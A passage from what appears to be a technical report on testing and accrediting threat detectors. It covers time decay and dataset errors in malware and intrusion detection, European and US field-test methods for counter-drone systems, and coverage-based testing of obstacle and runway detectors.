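MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested both detectors on data that was 90% malware, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even in the time-ordered test, close to the 0.95 that a program flagging every app would have scored.

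They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in use.

They also proposed a measure of decay, the area under time (AUT). If *f*(*k*) is the detector's score in month *k* of *N* test months, then

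AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2,

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. This is roughly the average score over the test period. Over two years, it was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. DREBIN did better than the network for the first few months, so the best choice would have depended on how long the buyer meant to keep the detector without retraining it.

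AUT is useful for comparing detectors, but an accrediting authority needs the monthly figures to set an expiry date. Four successive scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.6, and so does a constant score of 0.6.

### Ten common errors

Mixing dates is one of ten errors that Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences:

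| Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the conditions of use |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change later |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as future samples |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a clue that has nothing to do with the threat |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers choose settings or thresholds using the test set |
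| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides something that matters in use |
| Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore the rarity of threats when they interpret results |
| Lab-only evaluation | The tests leave out the practical conditions of use |
| Inappropriate threat model | The tests ignore attacks aimed at the detector itself |

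Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, a lab-only evaluation or inappropriate performance measures. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Some of these errors also occurred in the radiation portal tests, where contractors practised on the test material.

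Researchers often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues measured the effect of this sampling bias on DREBIN. When they took both kinds of app from Google's store, its detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address of Google's store had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, much as the grass had helped to identify vehicles in the radar images.

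Following the three time and ratio rules does not remove this problem. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained five detectors on harmless apps from one group of markets and malicious apps from another. On test apps chosen the same way, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.94. When they swapped the two groups of markets in the test, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, because the detectors had learned where apps came from.

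Chow and colleagues also found that a single time-ordered split can give an unusually high score by chance. They trained a detector called MalScan on one year's apps and tested it on the next year's. It scored between 0.42 and 0.53 for three pairs of years and 0.83 for the fourth. They recommend repeating the test from several starting dates and reporting the average and the spread. Labelling can also inflate scores, because researchers often discard apps that only a few antivirus programs flag, and these are probably among the hardest to classify. In a large public collection of Android apps, requiring at least four flags excluded more than half of the apps flagged by at least one program.

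### Faults in the CICIDS2017 dataset

Real network traffic contains private information, so intrusion researchers often use public datasets from test networks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built one such dataset, CICIDS2017, by simulating ordinary users and attacks over five days. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the dataset's recorded traffic, its labels and the program that divided the traffic into flows.

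The program treated a connection as closed when one side signalled that it had finished sending. The remaining packets then became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. For some kinds of attack, about half of the examples were just packets left over from closing a connection and contained no attack.

The labels were also unreliable. The dataset's creators had marked a flow as an attack if it passed between certain computers during a certain period, without checking its contents. Many of these connections had failed or carried no data from the attacker. After the researchers removed these and repaired the fragments, the number of web "brute force" attacks, which try many passwords, fell from 1,507 to 151. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic.

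A standard classifier scored 99% accuracy on both the original and the corrected data, because most of the traffic was harmless and easy to classify. But it detected only 45% of botnet flows (traffic from computers under an attacker's remote control) in the original data, where it had partly learned to recognise failed connections instead, compared with 99% in the corrected data. The 99% detection rate is still weak evidence of performance on other networks, because the attacks were simulated and the dataset's creators did not record how much they had varied the attack tools' settings.

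*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* later reported duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found many further errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and recommended that anyone who publishes a dataset also publish the rules used to label it.

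The dataset remains in wide use. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version with duplicates removed, which has 1.7 million flows but only 104 attacks on websites, 32 of them in each test set. Even if the flows were independent, catching all 32 would show only that a detector's true detection rate is at least 91%, at 95% confidence. All the traffic comes from one week in 2017, so no test on this dataset alone can measure how a detector's performance falls with time.

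### Opponents who adapt

A confidence bound assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases and occur in similar proportions. Even with a perfect dataset of past attacks, this assumption can fail, because attackers choose what to send and can change it when an attack fails. The assumption may be reasonable for rain or jet exhaust, which do not respond to the detector.

As with baggage scanners, a detector with a good average detection rate can still often miss one kind of attack. The average is Σ *wᵢDᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the share of attacks of kind *i* and *Dᵢ* is the detection rate for that kind. The attacker controls the weights *wᵢ*, so the guaranteed detection rate is at most the smallest *Dᵢ*. Attackers can also invent kinds that are not in the test, and past data give no lower limit on the detection rate for those.

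Attackers can also try more than once, so a product's detection rate per attempt isn't the share of attackers it will stop. If each of 100 different attempts had an independent 98% chance of detection, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, although real attempts are not independent.

Arp and colleagues recommend that testers imitate an attacker who looks for weaknesses in the particular detector being tested. They advise giving testers full knowledge of the design where possible, since a detector that is safe only while its design is secret may fail once an attacker learns how it works. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that researchers have developed separate methods for such tests, because an ordinary test set doesn't include an attacker who reacts to the detector.

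If testers find no weaknesses, that result is evidence only about the search they ran. The record should state what the testers knew, how long they worked, what they could change and whether the altered programs still functioned. A more skilled team might find one later, and the authority can't express that risk as a confidence bound.

### Retraining and its limits

The usual remedy for decay is to retrain the detector on recent examples. Kamol and colleagues tested this with 858,859 apps. They trained some models once, on apps from 2013, and updated others every month with labels for up to 400 new apps. The figures below are F1 scores for detectors that examine apps without running them. The two columns come from different algorithms, so retraining does not account for all of the difference between them.

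| Test years | Trained once | Updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 92% | 96% |
| 2016–2017 | 40% | 87% |
| 2018–2025 | 36% | 71% |

Monthly updates helped greatly but did not stop the decline. For the model trained once, the area under the ROC curve fell less, from 98% in 2014 to 84% in 2018–2025. This measure does not depend on the threshold, so some of the model's loss may have come from a threshold that no longer suited its scores. Resetting the threshold takes less work than retraining, but it still needs recent, correctly labelled examples.

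In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) found a steady decline in a more realistic test. They trained ten kinds of detector on apps from 2021, updated them with 400 labels a month, and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024. Every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month, and the best averaged only 43.5%. On three older datasets, however, some detectors held steady or improved, so a rate of decay measured on one collection of apps may not hold for another.

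These results probably overstate the benefit of retraining, because the experiment supplied correct labels immediately, whereas analysts take time and make mistakes. *CITADEL* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from fewer labels, points out that malware often changes abruptly. A monthly schedule may therefore be too slow when an update matters most. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the 2018 study, also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

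### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A detector can also decline to answer when it is uncertain and pass the case to an analyst, which makes its uncertainty score a simple runtime monitor. This works only if the uncertain answers are the ones most likely to be wrong. In Herzog and colleagues' experiment, the 400 apps a detector was most uncertain about each month contained, on average, at most 31% of its errors. Choosing apps at random would have caught about 12%, so the scores helped, but most errors never reached an analyst.

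Rejection lowered the F1 score of the remaining answers in nine of the 16 combinations of detector and uncertainty score, because it removed correct detections faster than errors. An analyst might still identify the rejected malware, so these F1 scores may understate the performance of the whole system. With the same predictions from the same detector, one uncertainty score reduced F1 by 13 points and another raised it by 4.

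The workload was also hard to control. The researchers reset the rejection threshold every month, aiming to refer about 12% of apps to analysts, but one detector referred 24%. A company with a fixed number of analysts would have built up a backlog.

Detectors for Windows malware show a similar weakness. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), a detector's F1 fell from 99.5% to 72.6% when the test files were packed (compressed or encrypted by a tool). The change mainly affected harmless programs. Rejection methods that relied on the model's own probabilities tended to accept more wrong answers after the shift. An authority therefore needs to test both the detector and the rejection method on later and unfamiliar data.

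### Public product evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs public evaluations of commercial security products. Its staff imitate the documented methods of known attackers on a test network and record which steps each product detects. Buyers can see from the results whether a product detects a particular technique and how much detail it gives the analyst.

The results don't give a detection rate for attacks in general, because the steps are not a random sample of what a buyer will face. They also can't give the false alarm rate on the buyer's own network, where the software and users are different. They describe the product only as it was on the day of the test. MITRE would have to repeat the test with new attacks, without letting the vendor update the product, to measure how quickly its performance falls.

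A buyer therefore has to do some of the validation. Fallon and Shimeall (2021), in *An Assessment of ML-Powered Security Appliances for Situational Awareness*, propose assessing a product as delivered, again after training it on the organisation's data, and again after configuring it for its needs. The assessor records what data the product needs, what it produces and who will maintain its models. This mainly checks whether the product suits the organisation and does not measure its detection rate. In 2021 they found no broadly accepted method for evaluating network defences that use AI.

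### Expiry dates and monitoring

An accreditation for a malware or intrusion detector should have an expiry date, and the product's history is the best basis for setting one. The developer could recreate the detector as it would have been at many past dates, using only the data and labels available then. Testers would run each version on data from the following months, in order, and record how long it took to miss its required detection rate or exceed its false alarm limit. The authority would make the accreditation period shorter than the shortest of these times, because with a period equal to the average, about half the versions would fail before their accreditation expired.

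The period might be short, because a five-point margin would last three to six months at the rates of decline that Herzog and colleagues measured. Commercial products may decline more slowly, but the vendor should have to show this with time-ordered tests.

The authority also needs the detector to be monitored in use, because the next change may be faster than any in the past. Analysts can measure false alarms by reviewing the alarms they receive, but missed attacks are harder to count because they raise no alarm. Suppose analysts check 400 randomly chosen apps a month and find 40 malicious ones, of which the detector caught 36. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%, so a fall of one or two percentage points a month could go unnoticed for a long time. On a company network, where attacks are much rarer, a random sample might contain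 no attacks.

Testers could also run newly discovered attacks against the detector each month, in an isolated copy of the network, before the developers have trained it on them. The organisation could store a sample of the files and traffic that the detector passed as harmless, and analysts could count the attacks it missed once the labels have settled, perhaps a year later. The count would show whether the expiry period was too long, though it would come too late to protect anyone from those attacks.

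Fallon and Shimeall note that malware blockers rely on frequent changes to their models and rules, so fully re-accrediting the system after each change would leave users with an outdated detector. The authority could instead accredit the update process. Each new version would have to pass an automatic test on the most recent attacks and on harmless software from the organisation, with separate limits for each kind of threat. The vendor would keep the previous version ready in case the new one failed. A new network design, new kinds of input data or a different intended use would still require a full decision.

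The accreditation must also specify what happens if the detector expires before a replacement is ready. Switching off an ageing detector could leave the network less safe than keeping it running. The authority might let it keep raising alarms for analysts but stop it from clearing files automatically. The authority should name the person who can make that change.

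## Drone detectors: common field tests in Europe and the United States

Testers have to fly drones outdoors to test a drone detector, and the weather, birds and radio traffic change from one flight to the next. They therefore cannot repeat a test exactly, as they can when they run a malware detector on stored files. A drone detector's results at one site may be weak evidence of how it would perform at another.

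*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes how buyers struggled to evaluate the many competing products that came onto the market around 2020. Police forces and other agencies ran their own trials, which were expensive and produced results that did not transfer easily to other places. Since then, the European research project COURAGEOUS and a US military task force have each written a common test method.

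### Sensors and sites

The European project examined 144 drone detection systems. Radio receivers were the most common sensor, found in 64% of the systems, followed by radar (55%), ordinary cameras (47%), thermal cameras (35%) and microphones (10%). About half of the systems used only one kind of sensor.

| Sensor | What it picks up | What can change the result at another site |
|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | Signals between the drone and its pilot | Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks |
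| Radar | Radio waves that bounce off the drone | Birds, terrain, heavy rain, other transmitters |
| Ordinary camera | Visible light | Darkness, fog, rain, glare |
| Thermal camera | Heat from motors and batteries | Hot weather, strong sun, fog |
| Microphones | The sound of the propellers | Wind, rain, traffic noise |

Small drones and birds can look similar to several of these sensors, so a system that rarely gives a false alarm at an inland airfield might give many at a harbour full of gulls. In a city, radio receivers have to pick out a drone's signal from thousands of others, which causes false alarms and makes it harder to locate the drone. Microphones may detect a drone up to a kilometre away in quiet countryside but only a few hundred metres in a noisy town.

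Weather can also change which of two systems performs better, because rain hinders cameras but has little effect on radio receivers. Manufacturers' data sheets generally don't mention the weather during testing, according to CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), which sets out the European method.

Many systems use machine learning to tell drones from birds or to recognise a drone's model. Most manufacturers that advertise artificial intelligence don't explain their classification methods, and CEN warns that some may use the term mainly to sell products. Acoustic systems need new background recordings or a new calibration at each site. A detector installed at a prison may therefore differ from the one that passed the test, so an accreditation record should include the recordings and settings for each site.

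### The European method

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published the method in October 2024 as CWA 18150. It is a workshop agreement, which interested parties draft and which is not an official standard. The drafters included police forces, INTERPOL, research institutes and companies such as Rheinmetall Air Defence, which makes anti-drone equipment.

The method covers detecting a drone, tracking its position and identifying what it is, but not stopping it. Testers treat the system as a black box and compare its output with what actually flew:

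1. The buyer picks one of ten standard scenarios or writes a new one. The ten settings are a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border.
2. The buyer states the required performance, such as the area the system must cover and the number of drones it must track at once.
3. Testers write a script for each flight, with the drone's model, route, altitude and speed. They also mark out a monitored area. The system must raise an alarm for every drone inside this area and should not raise one for drones outside it.
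4. The testers fly the drones with satellite-positioning loggers on board. The system records its detections and tracks in a common data format, using a clock synchronised with the loggers.
5. Analysts match the system's tracks to the recorded flights.
6. They calculate measures such as position error and the share of the flight that the system tracked. They convert each result to a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), according to what the buyer needs.
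7. They weight the scores by the buyer's priorities and combine them into totals for detection, tracking and identification.

A scenario works as a short statement of intended use. The prison scenario is set on a sunny morning, and the guards fly a friendly drone that a system has to tell apart from intruders. The airport scenario is set on a rainy evening with helicopters and planes nearby. Each scenario covers only one kind of weather and one time of day, so a system that does well in the airport scenario could still fail at the airport in fog.

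The buyer has to fill some gaps before testing. Many of the required values, including maximum drone speeds and the size of the area, are still marked "t.b.d." (to be determined). The written description of the nuclear plant scenario specifies a drone heavier than 15 kg, but the accompanying table gives a take-off mass below 4 kg. The buyer's choice between the two could affect the result, because larger drones are generally easier to detect. One requirement for government buildings sets a minimum share of missed drones, but the drafters presumably meant a maximum.

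Several scenarios also require the system to detect every drone "with no missed detections". As with the baggage scanners, no number of successful trials can show that a system meets this requirement.

### Ground truth in the air

The planned route can't serve as ground truth, because wind and the drone's own controls push the drone off course. CEN therefore recommends putting the same model of logger on every drone and using that model to measure the sensors' positions as well. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, a one-second clock error would look like a 20-metre position error in the detector.

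Analysts also need a rule for how close a track must be to a drone to count as a match. Some manufacturers claim to measure a drone's direction only to within 5°, which allows an error of about 87 metres at a distance of one kilometre. A track with that error would count as a detection if the analysts accepted matches within 100 metres, but as a false alarm and a missed drone if the limit were 50 metres.

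Birds and passing vehicles don't carry loggers. When a system reports a drone where none was flying, analysts can tell from the logger data that the report is false, but not whether a gull or a crane caused it. An accreditation record must include the cause, so testers should also film the sky or post observers. CEN suggests hiring a falconer so that testers know when at least one bird is in view, though a single trained falcon is a weak substitute for the flocks at a particular airport.

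### Scoring by duration

*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* defines correct and incorrect detections by how long they last:

- True positives are the time during which a drone was flying and at least one track that the system had identified as a drone matched it.
- False positives are the time during which the system followed something it had identified as a drone, but no real drone matched the track.
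- False negatives are the time during which a drone was flying without any such matching track.

Suppose that a drone flies for 300 seconds and the system tracks it for 240 of them. The system also follows a gull for 30 seconds and labels it a drone. There are then 240 seconds of true positives, 60 of false negatives and 30 of false positives. The system detected the drone for 240/300 = 80% of its flight, and its precision is 240/270 ≈ 89%. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, is

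2 × 240 / (2 × 240 + 30 + 60) ≈ 0.84.

Duration is a sensible measure for tracking, because a system that tracks a drone for one second scores much lower than one that follows it throughout its flight. But it doesn't show when the drone went untracked, which can matter to guards. If the missing 60 seconds came at the start, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would have travelled 600 metres before the first alarm, whereas guards might hardly notice short gaps later in the flight. CEN includes a separate measure of the delay between a drone's arrival in the monitored area and its first track, and buyers should look at both.

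The total detection time for several flights has the same weakness. A system that tracks nine out of ten equally long flights perfectly and misses the tenth has detected drones for 90% of the time, and so has a system that raises an alarm for all ten drones but loses each one for a tenth of its flight. The total duration of false alarms can also mislead, because 30 one-second false tracks add up to the same duration as one 30-second false track but could interrupt the guards 30 times.

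CEN defines the false alarm rate as the share of individual alarms that are false, so the figure depends on how many drones the testers fly. A system that gives two false alarms an hour would have a rate of 10% in a test where it detected 18 drones an hour, but 99.7% in an ordinary week with one real drone.

An hourly false alarm rate would be more useful for planning, and testers can measure it by leaving the system running when no test drones are flying. If false alarms occur at random and at a steady rate, three days without a false alarm would show, at 95% confidence, that the system averages no more than about one a day. A three-day test in January would be poor evidence of the false alarm rate in spring, when migrating birds arrive.

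### The trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain

The project first tested its scoring method in a simulation. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, so the researchers had no models of real products. They instead wrote a simple model of a generic detector and left out the effects of weather and radio interference.

They then held three field trials. The first, in Greece in March 2023, used the political rally scenario. Later trials at a military base in Belgium and a flight test centre in Spain used other scenarios, including the border ones. The teams flew commercial and home-built drones along programmed routes at different heights and speeds. Police units also flew unscripted missions to add more erratic movements.

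In the trials, testers carried out the whole method outdoors, from scripted flights to a separate score for each system. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* concludes that the method can detect differences in performance between systems. The project did not publish a ranking of products, and it withheld the performance data as security-sensitive, so outsiders can't check how large or consistent the differences were. The published account also doesn't compare one system's scores at different sites, which would be the most direct evidence on whether results from one site hold at another.

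### Repeatable and realistic tests

The same paper describes a conflict between two aims of testing. To find a system's limits, testers need to control the conditions and repeat each test. But buyers need a system that works day and night in all weather, which testers can establish only in conditions they don't control.

A tester who wants to measure the effect of rain should repeat a flight with nothing changed except the rain. Outdoors, the wind, light and birds will probably change as well. No laboratory is large enough for flights of several kilometres, so the test can't be moved indoors.

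CEN offers ways to partly account for changing conditions in field tests. Testers can run several systems at once so that they all face the same weather and birds. This works for cameras, microphones and radio receivers, but radars can interfere with each other and have to take turns. Testers also record the wind, visibility, temperature, light, noise and radio activity during each flight.

Analysts can use these records to explain a difference in performance only if the conditions vary separately. If it rained during every night flight, they can't tell whether the rain or the darkness caused the misses. Repeating a flight on the same afternoon would add little information because the conditions would be much the same.

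Another approach starts with a baseline, such as a radar's performance over flat, open ground. Engineers use software to predict how terrain, rain and the horizon would change that performance, then check the predictions with flights at the real site. The National Academies recommended a similar method for radiation portals, alternating between models and physical tests. This approach is harder to apply to a neural network that classifies tracks, because engineers have no comparable theory to predict how the network will respond to an unfamiliar bird.

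### How a weighted total hides a failure

A buyer choosing between products will probably want a single score for each. The invented scores below show the risk of relying on one. Each weight is the importance the buyer gives to a condition.

| Condition | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Clear night | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
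| Crowded radio band | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Weighted total | | 0.88 | 0.84 |

System A ranks first, although it hardly works in a crowded radio band. It would therefore perform poorly in a stadium when it is most needed, with tens of thousands of spectators carrying phones.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the buyer raised the weight of the crowded band from 10% to more than about 15%, and reduced the others in proportion, System B would win. Someone who preferred one product could choose weights that favor it, so buyers need to fix the weights before the test.

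Whatever the weights, the buyer should set a minimum score for each condition, as TSA sets a minimum detection rate for each category of explosive. With a minimum of 0.7, System A would fail. The buyer could then use the weighted total to compare the systems that passed. An accrediting authority might still accept System A for a remote site with little radio traffic, but only if the test report gave the four separate scores.

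Converting measurements to scores can hide information too. A detection range of one kilometre might earn a full score at a prison but half the score at an airport, where guards need more warning. The report should include the original measurements so that a buyer with different needs can rescore them.

### The US guidelines

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025 to coordinate its counter-drone work. The director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that the task force wanted to share the military's lessons with other government agencies because drones threaten both troops abroad and sites at home.

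In March 2026 the task force JIATF-401 issued standard guidelines for testing counter-drone technology. They require every evaluation to record the same core performance data, according to ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*. The task force wanted to make tests repeatable and keep results out of "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality", as DefenseScoop (2026) quoted from the official summary. It also hoped to eliminate redundant tests and show companies which capabilities to work on.

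At first the public could read only the summary. The task force later released the full, unclassified text (Department of War, *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*, 2026), so companies can collect data in the required form before a military test begins.

With common data, analysts can also combine results from different exercises, provided they keep the conditions separate and developers don't train their software on recordings that testers will use later.

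### Project Flytrap

The task force's standards were first used at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026. The US Army's V Corps led it, with British and Australian forces and several companies. Earlier rounds in Germany and Poland in 2025 had examined which systems suited units of different sizes, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Countering drone swarms*.

The 2026 exercise evaluated more than 20 systems. An army technical team took instrument measurements, and soldiers gave their opinions of the equipment (Department of War, *Joint Interagency Task Force Enables Standardized Counter-UAS Assessment*, 2026). The data were put into a common format that all the armed services and the other agencies in the task force could use.

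*Counter-drone crucible* (Elliott, 2026) reports that in one phase, US soldiers faced British paratroopers in simulated combat. An opponent who reacts to the defence makes a test more realistic but makes systems harder to compare. If one detector faces three drones at close range and another faces ten at long range, their detection rates don't show which is better. Scripted flights before or after the combat phase would give each system the same task.

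The official account of the exercise includes no detection or false alarm rates. According to the U.S. Army's *FlyTrap 5.0*, Sergeant First Class Tyler Harrington said at a press briefing that the exercise had revealed major gaps in what worked and what did not. Such comments can help developers improve a product, but an accrediting authority would need the underlying measurements.

The task force held another assessment at Fort Benning, Georgia, in July 2026. Soldiers tested Bumblebee V2, a drone that hits other drones, so the results concern interception more than detection. A task force official told Janes that using more varied target drones improves the test results, but CEN recommends flying the same drones in every test so results are comparable. Testers could do both by using a fixed set of drones to compare systems and a changing set that manufacturers have not seen. Without the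 second set, manufacturers could tune their software to the standard drones, much as the portal contractors did with the radioactive test materials.

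## Train obstacle detectors and aircraft landing systems: measuring coverage of conditions

A driverless train needs a detector that finds people, vehicles and fallen trees on the track ahead, and an aircraft that lands by camera needs one that finds the runway. Both detectors use neural networks that have to work in more kinds of weather, light and scenery than anyone can test, so the methods for testing them are relevant to threat detection even though a runway is not a threat. Engineers in these industries have published the most explicit methods for measuring how much of an operational envelope a test covers, probably because civil regulators will want that evidence before the systems carry passengers.

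### Counting combinations

Suppose a railway describes the conditions for its obstacle detector with six factors: type of obstacle, distance, light, weather, track curvature and background. If each factor has four levels, such as clear, rain, fog and snow for the weather, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Demonstrating a 95% detection rate for one combination takes 59 trials without a miss, so demonstrating it for all of them takes 241,664 trials.

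Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every combination of levels for only a few factors at a time. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 240 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. A test with a person in fog at night, for example, covers "person and fog", "person and night" and "fog and night", along with the pairs that involve the other three factors. A well-chosen set of about 20 tests can cover all 240.

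Combinatorial coverage is the share of such combinations that a set of tests contains. Developers can also calculate it for training data. In Shaya's radar experiment, the training images included all 40 vehicle types and both depression angles, but only 70 of the 80 pairs of vehicle and angle. Checking vehicles and angles separately would have missed this gap. The network identified just 9% of the vehicles in the ten missing pairs.

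This calculation is possible only if someone has recorded the conditions for each image. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried out a certification process on a detector that finds military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. Some of the image records did not give the lighting or weather. The assessors lowered the dataset's score for this. But their method combines the scores for all activities into a total out of 100, so good results elsewhere could make up for the gap, even though an authority would still not know whether the data included any trucks in fog.

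Covering every pair works well for ordinary software, where a fault that depends on two settings usually appears whenever they occur together. But a neural network might detect only nine out of ten people in fog at night, so one successful test of that pair is weak evidence of the detection rate. Repeating each of the 20 tests 59 times would take a manageable 1,180 trials. If the network missed no one, the trials would demonstrate a detection rate of at least 95%, but only for those 20 combinations, which are about 0.5% of the total.

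Some failures may also depend on three factors. If the detector misses people only in fog, at night and on a sharp curve, a set of tests that covers every pair will probably not include that case. Six factors form 20 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations of levels. That makes 1,280 combinations, of which 20 tests can cover at most 400. Covering them all takes at least 64 tests, which could still miss failures that depend on four factors.

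Even full coverage is limited to the factors and levels that the engineers listed. A single level called "fog" might include visibility of both 50 and 900 metres, and a factor that nobody listed, such as dirt on the camera, doesn't affect the coverage figure.

### A probability model of the railway

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) objects that combinatorial testing does not account for how often each condition occurs. The overall score can therefore be as misleading as the score of a chemical detector tested mostly in clean air.

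The proposed remedy is to build a probability model of the operational envelope and draw the tests from it:

1. Engineers write an ontology, a structured description of everything that can occur in the envelope. The railway example includes track, signals, road crossings, stations, woods, weather and vehicles. Each has properties, which the engineers divide into classes such as short, medium and long.
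2. They give each class a probability. In the example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight.
3. They describe how the properties depend on each other. High-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections than urban ones, so the engineers mark these properties as rising together, and an algorithm works out the joint probabilities.
4. A program draws random combinations according to these probabilities. One might be an urban line with five sections, the first of them short and curving to the left.
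5. The program then picks exact values within each class, such as 87 km/h from a class that runs from 50 to 150 km/h. A simulator can turn the result into images for the detector.

The third step makes the model practical to maintain. Without it, engineers would have to write out a separate probability for every combination of related properties and revise many of them whenever they added a class.

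Each class should be narrow enough that the detector's failure rate is about the same throughout it. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly ever achieve this systematically. In practice, they would make the model as detailed as their resources allowed.

Evidence for the method is limited so far. Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough probabilities gave much better results than combinatorial selection. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model to render test scenes for a railway obstacle detector. The 2026 report demonstrates the modelling but includes no detector test results, and some of its probabilities are placeholders. For example, it treats every number of track sections from three to seven as equally likely.

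An accrediting authority would have to approve the probabilities as well as the test results. Otherwise, a developer whose detector works badly in fog could improve its score by lowering the probability of fog in the model.

### When to stop testing

An end-of-test criterion fixes in advance how many cases the testers will run and how many failures they will accept. Let *p*₀ be the failure rate at which the detector is no longer acceptable, and *p* the lower rate that its developer expects. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for the number of random test cases:

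*n* ≥ [*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*)².

The value of *z*₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a detector that fails at rate *p*, and *z*₂ depends on the accepted risk of accepting one that fails at rate *p*₀. Both are about 1.645 if each risk is 5%. With a limit of 1% and an expected failure rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,130 cases, and the detector passes if it fails in at most 22 of them.

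Safety requirements can be far stricter. Wiesbrock mentions a detector that finds 99.9999% of people on the track, which allows one miss per million. If the developer expected half that failure rate, the same formula would require about 32 million test cases with a person in them. Only a simulator could produce that many, and it would need its own validation first.

The formula assumes the test cases are a random sample from the envelope. Many developers have test sets with a different mix of conditions, but they can correct for this by weighting the results. If class *k* has probability *wₖ* in use and the detector fails in a share *fₖ* of its tests, the overall failure rate is Σ *wₖfₖ*. Suppose half the test images show fog, which occurs 1% of the time in use, and the detector fails on 10% of the foggy images and 0.2% of the rest. Its failure rate on the test set is 5.1%, but the weighted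 rate is about 0.3%. The correction is impossible if a class has no test images, and unreliable if a common class has only a few.

### Rare and dangerous conditions

Wiesbrock argues that a test must be both complete, containing every relevant condition, and representative, containing those conditions in their real proportions. These aims conflict when a dangerous condition is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 cases involves a person on the track in night fog. A random sample of 3,130 cases has about a 73% chance of containing none, and testers would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Missing all of these people would add only 0.01 percentage points to a detector's overall failure rate, so the detector could easily meet a 1% limit.

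Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit separately to each group that matters, as TSA does for each category of explosive. To check the detection rate for people with dark skin, for example, testers would fix the skin colour and draw all the other conditions according to that group's probabilities.

They could do the same for night fog, but each extra group needs its own full set of trials. Someone also has to decide which groups to test. Accident records and the engineers' hazard analysis are better sources for this than a random sample, which can miss some dangers.

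A security detector needs separate limits even more, because an attacker can wait for fog. Representative sampling is better suited to measuring its false alarm rate, since harmless bags, birds and vehicles appear in proportions testers can measure.

### Deriving the envelope from recorded data

Engineers often state an envelope as a table of ranges. A table for an aircraft might allow altitudes up to 12,000 metres and speeds up to 900 km/h, so it would wrongly include flying at 900 km/h just above the ground. Engineers could add a rule to exclude that case, but some relationships between conditions are too complex to write down in advance.

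Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore calculate the envelope from recorded conditions. Around each record they place a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If *αᵢ*(*x*) is the value of function *i* at condition *x*, the combined score is

*α*(*x*) = 1 − Π [1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)].

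For example, two functions with values 0.6 and 0.5 at the same point give a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with separate records, so that no more than about 10% of valid records should fall outside.

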